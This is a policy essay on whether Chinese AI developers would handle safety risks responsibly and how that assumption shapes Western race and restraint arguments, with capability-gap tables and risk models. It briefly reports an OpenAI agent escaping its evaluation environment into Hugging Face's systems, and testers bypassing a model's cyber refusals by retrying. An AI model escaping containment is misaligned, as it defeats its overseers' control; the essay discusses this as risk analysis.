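# Would Chinese AI developers handle safety risks responsibly? The evidence, and how the assumption shapes Western race arguments

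## What the claim says, and the background needed to judge it

Western debates about how fast to develop AI often assume that Chinese developers would handle the risks of advanced AI less responsibly than Western ones. This claim is a premise of many race arguments, which hold that a Western country or company should develop AI faster, or refuse to slow down, because China would otherwise get ahead. The claim also matters to people who favour conditional restraint, a commitment to slow or stop development only if named rivals do so too, usually under verification. They need to know whether Chinese developers take the risks seriously, because such a deal would achieve little with a partner who ignored them.

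A recent example comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. But he warns that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* takes this passage as its starting point. The word "unpaced" implies that Chinese developers are careless, though Amodei does not call them that in the passage. He thinks full speed is too dangerous, so by his argument a rival who keeps to full speed is taking risks that nobody should take.

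The worry that Chinese developers would handle safety badly usually appears alongside a separate worry about how the Chinese government would use AI. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* starts from the view that democracies must lead in AI, because the CCP could use powerful AI to cement authoritarian rule. This worry is about AI that works exactly as its owners want, so proof that Chinese laboratories were careful about safety would not reduce it.

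### Three versions of the claim

People who make the claim can mean at least three things by it, and good evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who make this claim may mean that Chinese developers neglect severe risks today, without comparing them with anyone else. The relevant evidence is what the companies test, publish and withhold, and what outsiders find when they probe the models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 (Chinese releases, judging by the context), of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. This is evidence of neglect, but it is weaker than it first appears, because a company can test a model without publishing the results, and the 857 releases probably include many small models that could do little harm.

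They may mean instead that Chinese developers are less careful than Western ones. The 3.6% figure can't support this comparative version until someone counts American releases in the same way, since both sides might be negligent. Even evidence that covers both countries can mislead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. This partly supports the comparative version, but a model can do damage before anyone releases it. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* recounts how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its evaluation environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

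The frontier version is the prediction that Chinese developers would be careless if they reached the frontier, meaning they had the most capable general-purpose models in the world. Race arguments depend most on this version because they concern a future in which China leads. The evidence for it can only be indirect, and consists of the law, the incentives of companies and the state, and how precautions have changed as Chinese models have become stronger.

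Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk that American companies were debating. Xu said Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. The remark can be read in two ways, and one comment is not enough to decide between them. Perhaps developers become more cautious as they encounter risks, in which case limited precautions today predict little about how they would behave at the frontier. Or perhaps a senior executive heard of danger abroad and concluded that his own industry should go faster.

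So the neglect version could be true and the frontier version false, if companies become more careful as their models become dangerous. The reverse is also possible, because caution may be easy for a company that is half a year behind and much harder for one with a lead to protect.

### Who the developers are

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese industry into technology giants and startups. Among the giants, Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Tencent makes the Hy models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users. Among the startups, DeepSeek shook American markets in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot makes Kimi. MiniMax, another startup, is a subject of American complaints about distillation, which means training one model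 on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed 16 million Chinese exchanges with Claude, roughly 13 million of which it traced to MiniMax. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds its own models and studies their risks.

Most of these companies release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian. A company that small has fewer people to spare for safety testing, whatever its attitude to risk.

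"Chinese developers" is a loose category. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American leaders and a changing group of dozens in China. A careful report from Tencent is therefore evidence about Tencent rather than about Chinese developers as a group. If a single careless release could cause the harm, the least careful capable developer matters more than the average one, in China or anywhere else.

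### The dangers, and four tests of responsible conduct

The argument is mainly about two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties both to developers' choices. Misuse depends on the safeguards they build and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. These choices suggest four tests for any developer, Chinese or Western.

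The first test is recognising the risk. Thorbecke notes that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". DeepSeek passes this test, but writing a warning takes almost no effort, so recognition alone is weak evidence of responsible conduct.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such evaluations for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds. In one, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. In the other, it has to work through a simulated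 corporate network of about 20 machines in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The results indicate what a model could do if someone misused it. They are much less informative about what it would do unprompted, so assessing the risk of losing control of a model requires other tests. Chinese companies have begun to commission outside work on both dangers. Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

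Developers can then add safeguards. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs, monitor and ban users, or weaken a dangerous skill, as Thorbecke says Moonshot did with the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The safeguards also have to work. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

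The hardest test of responsibility is holding a model back when its safeguards fall short. Some developers commit to this in advance in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the developer would stop. Keeping the commitment takes time and money. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its guardrails. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released the weights in stages, and that Alibaba, also Chinese, kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Alibaba's decision is hard to interpret because a company can also make more money from a model that nobody else can run. The same doubt applies to American companies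 that keep their models closed.

### What anquan means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English-language AI debates, "safety" tends to suggest accidents and unintended system behavior, while "security" suggests hackers, spies or the protection of the state. A translator has to pick one or write both, and the choice can change what a policy appears to require.

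In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI, released a standard that requires developers to guard against 31 主要安全风险, or "main *anquan* risks". The list opens with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability", according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. If the phrase is translated as "main safety risks", an English reader will probably think instead of models that help to build weapons or get out of control. "Main security risks" would suit the opening entries better but would misdescribe others further down, some of which match international standards.

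The China Media Project concludes that Western observers have seen a convergence that does not exist. Its main example is a pledge on AI *anquan* that leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed in December 2024. The English version used the phrase "AI safety and security", and Western readers took it as agreement about catastrophic risk, although ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the CAC's standards.

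This is a fair warning, but it goes too far if it implies that *anquan* means only censorship. The same word is in the Chinese title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework's 2025 edition covers terrorists acquiring knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control over advanced systems. They also agree that political content has been the core driver of China's binding rules so far. A reader therefore has to look at the harms a Chinese text lists, not just the word *anquan*, to tell whether it recognises a severe risk.

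### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The size of the gap depends a lot on the measure. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has used it to compare Chinese models with American ones and, separately, open-weight models with closed ones from any country. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models on cyber tasks alone. Two newer figures come from the press. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives scores on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a percentage.

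| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, same index | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for open-weight models through most of 2025 |
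| Ahmed | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |
| China Daily | Top Chinese and American models, October 2026 | Around 3% in performance |

Six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag in general capability. Ahmed cites an Epoch estimate in that range for GLM 5.3, and the nine months in his headline is a projection. The 3% figure is hard to compare with the others because when two models both score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can correspond to a long lag.

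The true gap may be larger. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies keep their best models in-house for a time, which ChinaTalk estimates adds about two months to the gap. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American advances, through distillation and other channels. On cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated corporate network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not led the field in cyber even when new. AISI matched the Chinese models to American ones from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jump in cyber capability it saw in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

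The lag complicates the comparative version of the claim. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. One could therefore compare Z.ai's precautions in June with Anthropic's in February, when Anthropic's models were about as strong in this field, or with Anthropic's in June, when it had more dangerous models to guard. The February comparison seems fairer, although it is a little lenient towards Z.ai, which had four more months to read what Anthropic published about the risks.

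The frontier version of the claim has not been tested directly, because nobody has yet seen how a Chinese company behaves when it is in front. American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index.

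## How the assumption enters arguments for racing and for restraint

One argument for racing is that Chinese developers would be less careful, so China would cause a disaster if it led in AI. Another is that the Chinese government would use a lead to dominate other countries, which doesn't depend on how careful its developers are. Politicians and executives often don't distinguish between the two.

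### The safety version

The safety version has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control.
2. If Western developers slowed down, Chinese developers would reach the most dangerous capabilities first, or nearly so.
3. Chinese developers would take less care with those capabilities than Western ones.
4. Western developers would spend a lead on safety.

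The conclusion is that Western developers should stay ahead, and should never slow down by more than their lead allows.

Premise 3 is the assumption. If it is false, the argument fails, because being overtaken by an equally careful rival would not make a catastrophe more likely. The West would then have no safety reason to hurry and at least one reason not to, since hurrying leaves less time for testing. The premise combines the comparative and frontier versions of the claim, so it is also false if American companies take the same safety shortcuts under pressure from each other, however bad the Chinese record is.

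Even if all four premises are granted, the argument for racing also needs the leader to be able to protect everyone from the follower, because arriving first does not stop whoever arrives second from having an accident. If an American company builds a safe system in 2029 and a careless Chinese company builds an uncontrollable one in 2030, the American success does not by itself prevent the harm. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Alternatively, the leader might be able to make the others stop, by agreement or by force. Since racing adds risks of its own, the rival must also be careless enough to make those risks worth taking.

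### The power version

The power version shares only the premise about who gets there first:

1. Whoever controls the most advanced AI will gain enormous military and economic power.
2. If Western developers slowed down, China would get there first, or nearly so.
3. The Chinese government would use that power in worse ways than Western governments would.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the strongest form of this view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over most AI research, which would speed up progress and keep widening even a small gap between the leader and everyone else. The leader would use its systems to design weapons and defences, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberweapons that can disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It could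 then disarm its opponents with little loss to itself, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage.

Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine depends on the builders keeping control of what they build. A Chinese developer that lost control of its most powerful system could not use that system to dominate anyone, so the power version works best if Chinese developers are competent and careful. It is consistent to worry about both loss of control and domination as separate possibilities, though they can't both happen with the same system at the same time.

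The power version also has weak points. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the step from an AI lead to military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Fielding drones takes minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them, not just a higher benchmark score. He would worry much more about a particular gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, than about a general lead. None of these doubts concerns whether Chinese laboratories are careful.

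### What the advocates have said

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an early and influential statement of the race argument. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. He expected armed forces without superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) to become hopelessly outclassed within years. He also expected that once it was clear the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety norms.

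This is mainly the power version of the argument. Aschenbrenner presented safety as something the winner can arrange afterwards, and he also valued a comfortable lead because it would leave time for safety work. But his case for a decisive lead and a deal doesn't depend on Chinese developers being careless.

Amodei's earlier statements on China were also mostly about power. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he hoped that democracies could turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, he wrote that its releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line quoted by ChinaTalk. In an essay a year later, he described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his summary,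 "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He also ranked AI companies in the essay as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

The safety version is explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Amodei agrees there with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In the passage Bauschard reproduces, Amodei predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) He adds that even if those projects avoid the risks, China will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

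Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he turns to China. I don't think this is quite fair to the passage, whose "even if" covers both cases. The "even if" does mean that disproving the assumption would not defeat Amodei's conclusion, because he could still rely on his point about the drones.

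The claim that American companies are careful is weaker. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei discusses the agents that OpenAI lost control of in July and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. This is hard to reconcile with American companies "carefully preventing" the risks, unless he means that they are trying to.

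In November, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development would be undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also denied that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". That phrase closely resembles the safety version of the race argument, but he was rejecting it as an account of how Anthropic deals with other companies, and his September warning about China still stands.

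David Sacks, chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, answered Amodei's call for pacing with "go ahead", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic believed their unreleased models were dangerous, they could slow down without waiting for regulation. He added that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". A day or so later he told CBS News, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead", as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports.

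The two remarks are in some tension. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that they were the ones setting the frontier, so if both slowed down, the American lead would probably shrink, whether or not a regulator had ordered it. Perhaps he thinks a voluntary slowdown would be milder than a pause on all development.

Neither remark assumes that Chinese developers are careless. Sacks told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", so he seems to doubt premise 1 of the safety version as well. He did say that markets already reward caution, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous liability. If he is right, Chinese companies that sell to the same customers should also feel some pressure to be cautious, which would be evidence against the assumption.

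President Trump's statements are about winning. He called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is the power version of the argument.

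Industry had been making similar appeals for some time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Its message was "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that a Chinese victory was the greatest risk.

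The people who reject a slowdown most firmly hardly use the assumption, and evidence that Chinese laboratories were careful would probably not change their minds. The assumption matters far more to people who already think advanced AI is dangerous. They have the strongest reasons to slow down, and the argument that a rival would be careless is one of the few that could persuade them not to.

### Would China overtake, and would a lead go to safety?

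Both versions depend on China taking the lead, or coming close, if the West slows down. ChinaTalk disputes the common intuition that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and eventually pass, arguing that much of their speed comes from following closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese companies distil American models, reuse efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and buy the same training environments later and more cheaply. They would have less to draw on if the leaders slowed down.

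ChinaTalk supposes that following closely is worth about six months of progress to China, and that American companies hold each new model back for six months longer than they do now. Chinese companies would then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Restricting computing power, or the use of AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times the computing power of the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

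Nobody has tried these policies, so the estimates could be far off. Holding back releases also does not slow capability growth inside American companies, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, so it would address misuse by the public better than loss of control. But if ChinaTalk is roughly right, the United States has some room to regulate on its own even if Chinese developers are as careless as the assumption implies.

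The premise that Western developers would use a lead to work on safety has had less scrutiny than it deserves. Amodei does plan to use the time for better alignment, more research into what happens inside models, and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and the company's decision to delay pretraining a new model is some evidence of this.

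Critics doubt that such choices would last. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks a contest between a few unregulated companies for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he would not leave the companies to police themselves. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic's effort to lead draws other companies into racing as well. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which would mean that getting a lead uses up some of the time the lead is supposed to provide.

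Premise 4 is more believable if a law requires the safety work. Amodei seems to agree, because he wants governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

### Other policies that start from the same assumption

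Someone who believes that Chinese developers would be careless could argue for slowing China down rather than speeding up American development. The main tool for doing so is export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

For people who fear AI itself, the case for controls is that they allow more time for safety work. Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, so a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but the present lead is only about six or seven months. Cutting off what China learns from American advances might extend it to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates. No policy could achieve the whole gain, because China learns partly from published research and ideas that people pick up at parties. Gaining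 a year or two would therefore probably require tighter controls, action against distillation and some Chinese cooperation.

Anthropic has also argued for export controls on grounds of power. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says the task is largely to avoid squandering an existing advantage. The safety and power arguments both support export controls, so many defenders of the policy would still support it if the assumption turned out to be false. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, which is a reason to check its arguments with some care.

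The time gained through controls may be unusually dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 FP Analytics report that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AI that matches people across most tasks, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to a wider belief that whoever builds such AI first wins everything. These dangers have to be weighed against the benefit of delaying a careless developer, but if the assumption that Chinese developers are careless is false, that benefit largely disappears while the dangers remain.

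Arguments for conditional restraint also draw on the assumption, but only up to a point. If Chinese developers were as careful as Western ones, Western countries could slow down without asking for much in return. Distrust leads people to insist on matching commitments and inspection. But too much distrust makes a deal look worthless, because a country that ignored the danger would have little reason to sign and strong reasons to cheat. Advocates of a deal therefore have to assume that China is worried enough to want one but can't be trusted to comply without checks. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with serious attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance. Sacks sees less point in seeking a deal because he thinks China is unlikely to join.

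Export controls and a deal with China may also conflict. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls in place, but Beijing has dismissed his warnings about China as fearmongering. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Export controls can slow China indefinitely or serve as a bargaining chip, but the United States can't bargain with them if it has promised never to lift them.

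The same belief, that Chinese companies test too little, also supports a much friendlier policy in which foreign researchers help Chinese regulators make them test more. Supporters argue that China's government already has the tools. Its regulators make companies filter their training data and test models for banned political content before release, so they could also require companies to test whether models help with biological weapons and to publish safety frameworks. Chinese leaders have called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and a catastrophe would hurt China as much as anyone, so the proposal does not depend on goodwill towards the West. The proposal would also give foreign governments a reason to take Chinese offers of cooperation more seriously. It works only if the carelessness comes from missing rules or inexperience. If Chinese leaders had decided that speed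 was worth the danger, advice on testing would change little.

### Two challenges to the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not running the race that Americans describe, a contest to build superintelligence and gain a permanent advantage over everyone else. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the strong version of this story requires that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can hold its lead indefinitely. He grants that AI might plausibly reach such a point one day.

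If he is right that China isn't racing towards superintelligence, the premise that it would reach superintelligence first is weaker, because a US slowdown alone would be unlikely to put it ahead. The assumption also loses some support, because a developer in less of a hurry has fewer reasons to neglect safety. It could still be true, since a company that only wants to sell cheap and useful products can still fail to test them.

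One reply is that intentions can change quickly. Aschenbrenner expected China to become a formidable rival if the Communist Party mobilised for the race, whatever it was doing in 2024. Companies can also change course. Amadori and colleagues cite a report in which Alibaba's chief executive named human-level AI as the company's primary objective. A related reply is that capability matters more than declared aims. Governments can conceal or revise their plans, so a cautious rival prepares for what China could do with enough chips and engineers.

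I think these replies justify keeping a lead and watching closely for signs of mobilisation, but racing at full speed in the meantime needs a further argument. The point about capability also doesn't support the assumption, because a country's ability to build a dangerous system doesn't show how carefully it would build one. And if Chinese intentions can turn quickly towards racing, they might also turn towards caution after a serious accident.

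*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the conclusion that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, leaving aside China's aims. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this belief. On this view, an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. As an example of the belief's influence, he cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but which never became law. Supporters had warned that without the ban, America would lose to China.

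Abiri thinks the sacrifice won't produce the lasting lead, faster innovation, or greater national security it is meant to bring. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and he finds that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He expects AI without oversight to make the country less safe, first by making cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, later by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by leaving developers racing to deploy systems they can't control.

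It is hard to tell from Abiri's percentages how many months separate the two countries. Aschenbrenner would also answer that a lead of months is enough if AI research starts to accelerate itself. Abiri's point about innovation is weaker than it looks, because much of the research on regulation and innovation, as he acknowledges, concerns environmental rules. A factory that finds a cleaner process may well save money, but a rule requiring AI developers to slow down is intended to reduce their speed.

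His point about the spread of capabilities is stronger, and it applies even if the assumption is true. If a careless Chinese developer can reproduce an American advance within months, it will soon have every dangerous capability that an American company rushes to build.

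## How careless a rival must be before racing reduces risk

The safety version of the race argument is based on a comparison between a hurried Western developer and a careless Chinese one. Someone can accept that the Chinese developer would be careless and still doubt that racing reduces risk, because that depends on how careless it would be. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the threshold.

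### The threshold

Let w be the chance that China reaches the most dangerous capabilities first. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the West gets there first, and q the risk if China does. The total risk is then:

(1 − w)r + wq

A faster Western pace lowers w, but it probably raises r, because Western developers have less time for testing. Write w₁ and r₁ for a slow Western pace and w₂ and r₂ for a fast one. As long as racing does make China less likely to come first, it lowers the total risk only if:

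q > [(1 − w₂)r₂ − (1 − w₁)r₁] / (w₁ − w₂)

In a made-up example, r is 0.05 and w is 0.5 at the slow pace, and r is 0.10 and w is 0.2 at the fast pace. The numerator is 0.08 − 0.025 = 0.055, and dividing by 0.3 gives a threshold of about 0.18, or 18%. A Chinese developer with a 15% risk of catastrophe would be three times as dangerous as the Western developer at the slow pace. The assumption that the Chinese developer is less safe would therefore be true, but racing would still raise the total risk from 10% to 11%.

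If hurrying adds any risk, the threshold is always higher than r₂, so for racing to reduce risk, China has to be more dangerous than a West that is itself cutting corners. People who compare a careful American company with a careless Chinese one set the bar too low, because racing would make the American company less careful.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much ground the West would lose by slowing down. The other numbers stay the same here:

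| China's chance of being first if the West goes slowly | Racing lowers total risk only if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.24 or less | No possible value |

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn so much from the leaders. That scenario belongs near the bottom of this table, and if the argument is right, even a very careless China may not justify racing. If Western developers could instead speed up without adding any risk, the threshold would equal r, and any less careful rival would be a reason to race. Two people who agree about how careful Chinese laboratories are can therefore still disagree about racing.

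### When the rival responds

The calculation so far assumes that q stays the same whatever the West does. If q is 0.25, racing cuts the total risk from 0.15 to 0.13. But Chinese developers might respond to Western racing by rushing too, and if that raises q to 0.35, the total risk returns to 0.15 and racing no longer reduces it.

Western restraint might also make Chinese developers more careful. If a slower West brought q down from 0.25 to 0.21, the risk at the slow pace would be 0.13, the same as at the fast pace with q still at 0.25. A smaller change in q is enough here because China comes first half the time at the slow pace, compared with a fifth of the time at the fast pace.

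The formula has no term for war. If racing raised the chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe by slightly more than two percentage points, that alone would cancel the reduction in risk from 0.15 to 0.13. The formula also omits the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner, such as new medicines, which might justify some extra risk, and the danger from third parties, such as terrorists who misuse a model that someone else built carefully.

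More seriously, the calculation counts only the first developer to arrive. If being first gives no protection and each side's system carries a separate risk, then with q at 0.25 the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 29% at the slow pace and 32.5% at the fast one. Racing then increases the risk for any q below 1, because the careless rival's system arrives anyway.

Finally, the formula assigns no loss to a safe Chinese victory, which people who fear Chinese power will reject. If they think such a victory would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, then in the original example they would favour racing even if q were only 0.10, the same as the risk from a racing West. The power version of the argument can therefore justify racing even where the assumption is false, for anyone who dislikes a Chinese victory enough.

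### Why ordinary teams cut corners

A developer's position in a race may make it careless, whatever its attitude to risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that all have the same attitude to risk. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

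A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to an equally safe rival, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the added danger balance when s = μ/(en), and no team wants to cut further. Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams and rises with μ, because skill then counts for more than cutting safety.

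If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up, Δ, limits how safe it can be. If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, it is worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake by taking even fewer precautions. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. When e is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4.

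With two teams and μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows that cutting corners could decide the race. But once teams know their own strength, knowing their rivals' strength too can make the race safer if enmity is low.

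These exact percentages tell us little about real laboratories, which don't choose a safety level once and then wait for the result. The link between a lead and safety is more useful. It partly supports the case for export controls, since a developer that is further ahead can take more precautions, but lower enmity between the teams has the same effect. If the model is right, distrust can also do harm even when it is mistaken, because a team that expects its rival to be reckless has more to gain by beating it and so takes fewer precautions.

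### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. A promise to hold back is then worth little, since each side gains by breaking it. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too and races only if it fears the other will, so good monitoring can prevent a race.

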